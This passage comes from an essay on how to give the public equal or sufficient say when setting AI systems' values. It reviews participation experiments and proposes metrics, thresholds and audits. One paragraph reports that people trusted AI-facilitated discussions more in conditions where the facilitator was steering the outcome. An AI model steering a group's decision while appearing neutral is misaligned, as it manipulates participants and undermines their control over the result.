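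The experiment has other limits. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, an experiment with groups of 29 can reliably detect only differences of more than 0.7 points, and the highest and lowest means differed by 0.28. Participants discussed one political video and were younger and more liberal than the US public. Some doubted that their votes would change any real model, so they may not have cared much who had more tokens.

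It is also unclear how much participants knew about one another's power. Sharma and colleagues did not tell people which group they were in. One participant praised quadratic voting because the square root applied "even if sometimes someone had more token than me", so at least that person knew inequality was possible. Anyone who didn't know that others had 16 times as many tokens couldn't object to it, so their high ratings would be weak evidence that inequality is acceptable.

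No group had a guaranteed minimum say. The people with 25 tokens had some say, but nobody had worked out whether it was enough. No group used one person, one vote either, although Sharma and colleagues claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants significantly more impact than that system would have. The team had earlier tried ranked and quadratic voting with disabled people in the US and people from the Global South. According to *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), the two groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the voting methods, but people who trusted AI and people who distrusted it reported different levels of satisfaction.

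### Having a voice that changes nothing

Psychologists who study procedural justice, or how fair people find the way a decision is made, have run many experiments on voice. In a well-known one, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave participants a task and a goal for it. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and some couldn't give it at all.

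People who spoke too late to change anything still found the procedure fairer than people who had no chance to speak. Those who spoke before the decision found it fairest. Feeling some control explained part of the benefit of speaking, but not all.

This result supports guaranteeing everyone a voice, even where they can't have much influence, and asking people before the developer has made up its mind. A less scrupulous developer could instead conclude that it can make a decision seem fairer by inviting comments after the decision is final. However, the experiment isn't evidence for enough say over equal say, because it didn't test how people react to knowing that somebody else was treated better.

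In both laboratory and real teams, Colquitt (2004) found that people's reactions to their own treatment depended partly on how fair the procedure was to their teammates. One explanation, which goes back to Lind and Tyler, is that people judge how much a group values its members by how fair its procedures are. If so, a participant who learns that others had more time to speak may conclude that the organisers value her less, even if she had all the time she needed. This is close to Christiano's argument for visible equality.

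On the other side, Lind, Kray and Thompson (1998) found that being denied a voice affected people's opinion of an authority much more than hearing that it had ignored somebody else. An organiser with limited money might infer that they should first make sure nobody goes unheard. But like the cases of disenfranchisement, this finding can't show whether people object to having less say than others or to having too little.

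Giving people a say can also backfire if others ignore them. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes 96 Korean participants in 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior who disagreed with them. When an AI system relayed the juniors' views anonymously, mixed with arguments of its own, the juniors contributed more but felt less safe, because the seniors discounted messages they thought came from a machine. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* adds that anonymity made this worse, since juniors watched the group dismiss their opinions without anyone knowing whose they were.

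In another condition, the AI system raised counterarguments on its own. Juniors were more satisfied and felt less isolated, even though the system wasn't relaying anything they had said. A developer that counted messages would have thought the first system gave juniors more say.

People may also feel included when participation hasn't become more equal. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people discussed how to divide $7,200 in real money among charities. They preferred discussions that an AI system facilitated and gave inclusiveness as their main reason, but neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. People also trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator was steering the outcome. An organiser who relied on trust to choose between equal say and enough say might therefore end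 up choosing the most persuasive facilitator.

### How much dissenters changed a group's statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, offers a more direct measure of a minority's influence. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in the UK, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

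Each person wrote an opinion privately. A language model drafted possible group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then simulated an election that gave each member's predicted ranking equal weight, and kept the winner. Members ranked several statements produced in this way, wrote criticisms of the winner and then ranked revised statements.

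To measure the minority's influence, the researchers converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line running from disagreement with a policy to agreement. They then estimated the weight $w$ in

$$s = w\,m + (1-w)\,M,$$

where $s$ is the position of the group's statement, $m$ is that of the minority's opinions and $M$ is that of the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. In the first statements $w$ was 0.29, which is what equal weight per person would give. After the criticisms it rose to 0.36. If the majority's position is 0 and the minority's is 10, the statement moved from 2.9 to 3.6, and each dissenter then had about 1.4 times as much weight as each member of the majority.

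In the three main sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. To test whether this was because they had put more work into it, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write criticisms and compare revised statements with ones that did not reflect those criticisms. People still ranked the revised statements higher. So most participants liked a result that gave dissenters somewhat more than an equal share, although nobody had told them about the weights.

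Dissenters gained more influence over the statement than over people's opinions. In discussions that began with some disagreement, the majority grew 29–32% of the time and the minority 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that the majority grew more often simply because people had read more statements on its side. Groups that only read one another's opinions, without the machine, did not become less divided.

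The 0.36 is also an average over many groups, so some minorities may have had no influence. A person in one of those minorities gains nothing from the influence of dissenters in other groups. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the machine's voting rule lets even a slight majority override a minority. In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half the group prefers the insult, it wins.

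Chooi and colleagues propose giving every coalition of voters a veto in proportion to its size, as Alamdari and colleagues did for AI policies. In a group of five choosing among 16 statements, one dissenter could rule out the three she liked least. This guarantees people a minimum say in every group, though like other vetoes it doesn't guarantee them a statement they like. So far Chooi and colleagues have tested their method only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. In those tests, the machine's rule sometimes chose statements that such a veto would have blocked by a wide margin.

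Ordinary language models may do less for minorities than the Habermas Machine, which DeepMind trained specifically to write statements that groups would endorse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority views. Outside judges saw no significant difference between even the Habermas Machine and human mediators in whether their statements included the minority's view, though they thought the machine captured the majority's view better. A developer can't assume that a chatbot asked to summarise 1,000 comments will give the group of 20 even its proportional share of the summary.

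Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. They again found that participants preferred the revised statements and ended up less divided. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out that the questions and data are public, so other researchers could check how often a minority's weight fell close to zero.

Critics have mostly questioned how the experiment defined success. A critique in Communications of the ACM argues that it measured agreement and endorsement but left out social factors, and that respect between participants requires them to deal with one another directly. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that participants trusted the machine partly because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method. Spang and Coeckelbergh's title, *A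 fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, makes the same complaint that Brighouse and Fleurbaey make about equal votes. On the voting age, for example, the simulated election gives a 15-year-old no weight, because all the participants were adults, and gives the 15-year-old's aunt the same weight as anyone else.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have compared equal votes with a guaranteed minimum in setting an AI system's values, though running one wouldn't be especially difficult. The developer could ask 800 members of the small religious community and 800 other people to rate the same 60 rules and mark the three that mattered most to them. It could then calculate two results from the same answers, so any difference between them would be due to the method. The first would include every rule that a majority supported, after weighting the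 community back to its share of the public. The second would be calculated the same way but would guarantee the community at least two of the rules its members marked most often.

To find out what people thought of the two methods, the developer would show half of the participants the first result and half the second. It would tell half of those who saw each result how the method had treated other people, and tell the rest only which rules had passed. With 200 community members and 200 others in each of the four groups, the experiment could detect a difference within either population of about 0.28 points, which was the gap between the highest and lowest means in the Inclusive.AI experiment.

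If outsiders accept the second result until they learn about the guarantee, they probably object to the unequal treatment rather than to the two rules. If they still accept it afterwards, and community members are much happier with it, that would favour a floor. Participants would have to rate voice, influence and satisfaction separately.

A second experiment could test voice by varying how long people have to speak. The developer would first find out how long most people need to explain their main objection. If they need 8 minutes, it could then compare groups in which everyone has 10 minutes, groups in which half have 10 and half have 20, and groups in which everyone has 2. Someone who thinks inequality doesn't matter once people have enough time should expect the first two arrangements to seem equally fair. An egalitarian should expect people with 10 minutes to mind when others have 20,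 but only a strong egalitarian would expect them to prefer that everyone have 2.

In both experiments, the developer should publish the minimum before collecting any answers. Otherwise it could try several minimums and report the one that makes its preferred method look fairest.

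## Choosing a rule and checking whether an exercise met it

Nobody has yet shown by experiment which standard participants prefer, but organisers have to design their exercises anyway. A guaranteed minimum takes very little away from other people at some stages and much more at others, so it makes sense to choose a standard for each stage.

A developer can start by leaving some questions out of the vote. Ovadya and colleagues think users should ideally make most choices about AI for themselves. They see a stronger case for a collective decision when it affects third parties who can't easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. By this test, each user could choose whether to get prayer reminders, but the public should vote on rules for how the chatbot describes a religion to strangers.

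### Where a minimum costs little

A minimum number of respondents from each small group is the easiest guarantee to recommend, because weighting can still give every member of the public the same say in the total. Without a minimum, organisers may hear mostly from people who already trust them. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* notes that younger people, people with less education and people in groups that face discrimination report less trust, and they are presumably also less likely to answer an invitation.

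But meeting the minimum is cheap only for groups whose members already answer online surveys. *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit* (Chagas, 2026) compares efforts to help people get online in two US cities. In Denver, the housing authority reached people through places they already trusted. In Atlanta, the programmes had no such go-betweens and remained invisible. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) similarly argues that organisers need community organisations to reach people who would never join an online consultation. A developer that recruits 100 members of the religious community from an online panel may meet its target and still miss the members it knows least about. It should either pay for local partners or admit that its results don't cover people who are offline.

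To set the agenda, the developer could let each participant back one proposal and put every proposal with 20 backers on the ballot. With 1,000 participants, at most 50 proposals can qualify, and the community of 20 can get one proposal onto the ballot if all its members back it. Nobody has to adopt that proposal, so the other 980 people lose only the time it takes to vote on it.

A place on the ballot may do little for people who are going to lose the vote, and this method may favour whoever is best organised. Twenty people who dislike the community could use it to force a vote on an insulting rule. To prevent this, the developer would need to publish grounds for refusing proposals, which would give its staff back some control over the agenda.

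Giving everyone enough time to speak is also fairly easy. Suppose people need eight minutes to explain their main objection. If 1,000 people spoke one after another, they would take more than 133 hours, but 125 groups of eight meeting at the same time would finish in just over an hour. An egalitarian will reply that extra minutes matter even after everyone has had eight, since people who talk longer may win more votes, as agents with longer messages did in the simulated budget discussions. This is a good reason to cap speaking time when a discussion leads straight to a vote, but a weaker one when staff are only collecting objections.

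### Where equal votes are the better default

Equal votes are the natural default in a final vote that binds the developer. Giving some people extra votes weakens everyone else's, and anyone can check that the votes were equal.

The 20, who lost every time with equal votes, have good reason to dislike this advice. A binding vote would make their position worse, because a developer that has promised to adopt the result can no longer step in to help them. Giving them extra votes is an unreliable remedy, since it may change nothing until they have enough to win every time. Limiting what the vote can decide is usually better. Before anyone votes, the developer could publish a few protections that no majority can remove, such as a rule against ridiculing anyone's religion. The majority could fairly complain that it has lost control over some of the questions it cared about most, so the list should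 be short and the developer should explain each item.

Equal say and enough say conflict most when the list of principles is short. If a constitution has room for only ten, giving a place to one group takes it from another. When the principles are compatible, a proportional rule seems the best compromise, since it needs neither a list of groups nor extra votes. When two principles contradict each other, an equal vote between them is probably the fairest way to choose.

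The majority's complaint about proportionality is serious. In the example with groups of 70, 20 and 10, only 10 people approved one of the ten principles, but it would apply to all 100. A small party with one seat in a parliament can't impose a law on everyone this way, because it still needs a majority to pass it. The developer could ask people which principles they could not accept and exclude any that most people reject. But a hostile majority could then reject everything the small group proposes. The developer has to decide whether it is more worried about hostile majorities or eccentric minorities, which will depend on the subject.

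### Who sets the threshold

Every minimum needs a number, and the choice of number can decide the result. Baum's objection to letting society's values decide whom to include also applies to letting the public choose this number, because someone would first have to decide who votes on it and how to count them.

Organisers know what each minimum costs, but they have an incentive to choose one that they have already met. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) raises a similar worry about safety testing, that the results can't reassure a rival lab or government if AI labs hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. Participants don't have this conflict of interest, but most of them may not need the minimum and may set it too low for those who do. Members of affected groups know best what they need, but they have a reason to ask for more, and it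 is often unclear who can speak for them. An outside body has less at stake, but somebody has to appoint it and pay for it.

One reasonable arrangement is for affected groups to supply the evidence and an outside body to set the minimum time each person gets, within a budget the developer has published. Suppose 50 people take part in a pilot, including 25 members of the religious community, and the organisers time how long each person takes to explain their main objection. If 45 of them finish within eight minutes, the outside body might set the minimum at eight and offer more time to anyone who needs it. Before doing so, the body should check that the five slower people don't all come from the same group.

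A minimum for influence is harder to derive. The body could require that any objection from at least 20 participants gets a reasoned reply from someone with the authority to change the rule, but strictly speaking this guarantees only voice. To guarantee influence, the body would have to ensure that some objections succeed, for example by reserving a place on the list of principles.

All this would be excessive for a two-week survey that only advises the developer. Its organisers could borrow a minimum from an earlier exercise, as long as they explain where it came from and why it suits their own.

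### Committing before the results are in

Whoever chooses the threshold, the developer should publish it before anyone sees the results. It should also publish the aggregation rule, the groups it will check, how it will calculate each score, and what it will do if people fall below the threshold. That planned response matters most, because without one, failing to meet the minimum would change nothing. For example, the developer could promise to reopen the agenda if more than 5% of participants, or more than 20% of any group, fall below the threshold.

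The choice of cut-off can greatly change how much consensus an organiser reports. In an online exercise that vTaiwan reported on, participants from around the world voted on 389 statements about priorities for AI. At least 70% of them agreed on 307 statements (79%), and at least 90% agreed on 171 (44%). An organiser who chose the cut-off afterwards could report either figure as the level of consensus. On another topic, regional and cultural variation in AI, a group of young people reached 70% agreement on only 2 of 51 statements and 90% on none, so the choice would have made little difference.

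Organisers should therefore publish results for several nearby thresholds. If the same rule wins at all of them, there is no need to argue about the exact number. If the winner changes, readers should know that the outcome depends on the threshold.

Publishing the rules early also helps people exploit them. Campaigners who know that 20 backers secure a place on the ballot will recruit 20 backers. When participants can use a guarantee without knowing a particular number, the developer can deposit that number with the outside body and release it after voting closes.

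### Measuring equality and sufficiency

Suppose five participants each wrote ten comments, and staff gave reasoned replies to 9, 8, 6, 4 and 1 of them. The participants' scores are then 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. An egalitarian would want to know how widely the scores are spread. One measure is the Gini index, which is about 0.29 here.

A sufficientarian with a threshold of 0.5 would ask how many people fall below it, which is two out of five, or 40%, and how far below it they are. If $x_i$ is person $i$'s score, $F$ is the threshold and $n$ is the number of people, the average shortfall as a fraction of the threshold is

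$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\; F-x_i)}{F}.$$

The person with 0.4 lacks a fifth of what they need, and the person with 0.1 lacks four-fifths. Everyone else's shortfall counts as zero, so the average shortfall is $(0.2+0.8)/5 = 0.2$. Economists use the same formula to measure poverty.

| Scores | Gini index | Share below 0.5 | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.29 | 40% | 0.20 |
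| 0.3 for all five | 0 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.17 | 0% | 0 |

Staff who ignored most of each person's comments would produce the second row, which is perfectly equal. In the third row, two people get twice as many replies as the others, though everyone has enough.

The share of people below the threshold and the average shortfall can change independently. If staff had answered four of the last person's comments instead of one, 40% of the five people would still be below 0.5, but the average shortfall would be only 0.08. The share also depends on the threshold. With the original scores, 20% of people fall below 0.4 and 60% below 0.7.

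The developer should also report these figures for each group. If the 20 people in the community each scored 0.1 and the other 980 participants scored at least 0.5, only 2% of all participants would be below the threshold, and the average shortfall would be 0.016. Within the community, 100% would be below the threshold, and the average shortfall would be 0.8.

Staff could raise everyone's score by sending the same polite reply to every comment, so someone outside the company should read a random sample of replies and judge whether they address what people wrote.

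### Removing a group's answers

The developer can measure a group's influence by removing its answers, rerunning the aggregation and seeing what changes, whereas a thoughtful reply to a comment doesn't show that the comment changed anything. The table shows how many principles would change in the example where groups of 70, 20 and 10 approve separate sets and the developer adopts ten.

| Group removed | Most approvals | Proportional | One each, then most approvals |
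|---|---|---|---|
| The 70 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| The 20 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two smaller groups' answers don't change the outcome if the developer adopts the principles with the most approvals, but they do under either of the other rules.

The test is harder to interpret for the community that lost 60 votes. Removing its answers would change nothing, but if the votes were lopsided, neither would removing any 20 members of the majority. So the developer should compare the community with randomly chosen groups of 20, and separately count how often each group got the result it wanted. That count would set the community apart even if the removal test didn't.

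Removing a community's answers can also miss its influence in a close vote. Suppose 20 of 1,000 voters belong to the community, and all 20 support a rule, along with 495 of the other 980. The rule passes with 515 votes out of 1,000, and it still passes with 495 out of 980 after the developer removes the community's answers. But if the 20 had voted against it, it would have failed with 495 out of 1,000. The community had the power to decide the result, and the developer can detect this by reversing its answers instead of removing them.

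For methods like Polis that sort people into groups by their votes, the developer has to repeat the sorting as well as the counting. Otherwise the test will miss a community's effect on which groups formed.

### Whether the result reached the model

The developer should keep a public log that shows whether staff adopted, reworded, merged or rejected each winning proposal, and why. Readers could then compare how staff treated proposals from different groups. Suppose staff adopted only 3 of the 12 winning proposals from one community, but 40 of the 80 from other participants. With so few proposals, the difference could be due to chance, but the reasons in the log would help readers judge whether it was.

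The developer then needs to find out whether the model behaves differently. Before training begins, members of the community and other participants could write test questions for each adopted rule and keep them hidden from the staff who train the model. Raters would then compare the new model with one trained in the same way but without the public's rules. They would not be told which model was which. If the model without the rules follows the rule about religious fasting in 60% of 200 test conversations and the new model follows it in 85%, the improvement is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Some of the raters should come from the community, because outsiders may not recognise an answer that its members find disrespectful.

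The developer should report results for each rule separately, because a model could follow 50 rules better and ten worse, and those ten might be the ones the community cared about. It should also repeat the tests for each new model it releases, since later training can undo the changes. The white paper from the Citizens' Track on AI lists community audits as one way to hold those in power to account, and these tests would give a community something specific to audit.

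### How an exercise can pass the checks and still fail

The easiest way to pass a sufficiency test is to choose a low threshold. If the developer had set it at 0.1 in the example with five participants, all five would have counted as having enough say, including the person whose comments staff ignored nine times out of ten. Chagas warns that participation without trust "becomes decoration", and a threshold of 0.1 would let the developer call decorative participation adequate. Requiring the developer to explain what its minimum enables people to do would help, because it's hard to think of anything that one reply in ten is enough for. Egalitarians can fairly say that their standard is harder to weaken, because "the same as everyone else" doesn't depend on anyone's choice of number.

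But giving people equal votes takes little control away from a developer whose own staff have written every option. Baum mentions loaded questions as one way designers can manipulate the values they claim to measure. To check for a restricted agenda, the organisers could ask a separate random sample to propose rules without seeing the staff's list, then count how many of the most common proposals are missing from the ballot. To check for loaded questions, they could randomly split the participants in half and give each half a different wording of the same question.

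Guaranteeing principles to groups gives people a reason to create more of them. If every group is entitled to one principle, the 20 people in the middle group could present themselves as two groups of 10 and get two. Organisers can also cheat by defining groups so broadly that a small community is counted as part of a larger one. The developer should therefore define the groups in advance, scale each group's guarantee to its size and report the results for at least one other way of dividing people.

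Proportional approval voting has no official groups to split, but people can gain by voting tactically, hiding some of their approvals. Suppose all 100 people like a principle about honesty. It will be adopted even if the 10 members of the smallest group leave it off their ballots. If they do, the method will count them as having won nothing so far, and their own favourite principle will add 10 points to a list instead of 5. Baum notes that research by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that, under common conditions, voting methods can't avoid giving people an incentive to vote tactically.

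False identities threaten both standards. Someone with 20 accounts could put a proposal on the ballot alone. Quadratic voting is especially vulnerable. A person with 100 tokens can cast 10 votes for an option, but if she divides the tokens equally among four accounts, each can cast 5, for a total of 20. Her total grows with the square root of the number of accounts.

People can also pretend to belong to a group. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 20 members of the religious community, and 1% of the other 980 falsely claim to be members, perhaps to qualify for another paid survey. About a third of the apparent members would then be outsiders. Identity checks would catch some of them, but could also scare away the people a guarantee is meant to help, such as members of a persecuted religion. A local organisation they trust might be able to confirm their membership without passing on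 their names. Before the exercise starts, the developer should pay outsiders to try to get past its safeguards.

### What the Democracy Levels framework adds

The Democracy Levels framework by Ovadya and colleagues covers more than how to count people. At level 4, an organisation commits to holding a binding process whenever a certain condition is met, such as the release of a new model. At level 5, a democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes. The framework also includes a Democratic System Card, a list of questions about the quality of a process, the organisation's ability to hand over power, and the public's trust.

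The framework draws on both standards. Its definition of democracy requires a kind of equality at an essential stage, but the card's question about representation is whether it is "sufficient" when people propose decisions and when they make them. Ovadya and colleagues also think a process has to be good enough for the power it will have. A panel that knows little about AI may be good enough to advise a company but not to bind it. This is a helpful way to think about thresholds because it connects "enough" to what people are deciding.

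The card contains no numerical thresholds, though, and its questions don't directly cover how evenly participants shared influence or how far anyone fell short. Organisers would have to add those measurements.

Under the framework, a process can also have a lot of power without treating people equally. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, although the board wasn't meant to be democratically representative. They put Collective Constitutional AI, which used a roughly representative sample of Americans, at level 1. They think it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, edit and accept or reject the public's statements. So publishing the rules first can give the public more power as well as make it harder for organisers to cheat.

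### Two proposals from 2026

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. After three months of briefings, they would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. To win federal contracts, a developer would have to train its model on one of the three. The candidate constitutions would come from AI labs, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 electronic signatures. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check the candidates for gaps and risks but wouldn't choose between them.

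A simple lottery gives everyone the same chance of serving, but about 13% of councils chosen this way would have nobody from a community that made up 2% of the population. Frazier wants the Council to be representative, so he could accept quotas that reduce this risk.

Access to the agenda would be much less equal. Labs and research organisations would need no signatures, but a community of a million adults would need one in ten to sign, and a community of 80,000 could never qualify on its own. A signature requirement keeps the list manageable, but the Council could also do that by reserving a few places for the most popular submissions from groups too small to collect 100,000 signatures.

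The result would also depend on the Council's voting rule. If the three constitutions with the most approvals won, 51 members who agreed could choose all three. A proportional rule would guarantee at least one place to a bloc of 34. But each lab would then decide which of the three to adopt, so the constitution the 34 chose might never be used to train a model. Labs could also give up the federal contracts, although Frazier expects few to do so. For the federal government, the scheme might reach level 4, because a new Council would take over every two years. A simple check for the labs would be to compare the constitutions they submitted with the ones they used to train their models. If these were the same, the Council would have changed very little.

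The Citizens' Track on AI aims mainly to guarantee people a voice. Its supporters want the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, to take account of public discussions around the world. In Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the organisers describe three formats: short community conversations, longer community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) says "docking points" would link such assemblies to global institutions. Davies suggests, for example, that a transnational assembly could contribute to the Dialogue's agenda and have slots in the programme.

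Davies gives particular attention to people whom the Dialogue might otherwise miss, including indigenous communities, data-labelling workers and people who don't use AI but whose jobs or schools it affects. Someone who thinks people are owed enough say would want organisers to do this first. He points to a climate assembly as a model for a global one. It selected 100 people by lottery and gave them more than 40 hours of learning. With only 100 places for the whole world, a country of 40 million people would have no member in about 60% of simple random draws.

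Local assemblies could include many more people, but someone would have to decide whether a report from 12 people counts as much as one from 300. Giving every report equal weight would reward organisations that split a large meeting into several small ones. As with written comments, this matters mainly if officials treat the reports as votes.

The more serious doubt is whether anyone would have to act on the assemblies' recommendations. DemocracyNext, which favours local and regional assemblies, objects that no global public authority has real enforcement powers. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, want to judge the Dialogue by what follows from it, and recommend a clear reporting cycle and a formal route for evidence. On the Democracy Levels scale, assemblies that only inform the Dialogue would be at level 1.

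Advice can still have an effect when it reaches someone with the power to use it. Davies reports that more than 1,000 students discussed AI in class over six weeks in 2025, and that their views led the UK government to change its standards for generative AI in schools. He wants a standing Citizens' Track to record how public input shapes the Dialogue and to tell participants what happened. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI was still designing its toolkit for community assemblies, so it could still include a form that records each recommendation, who made it, who replied and what changed.
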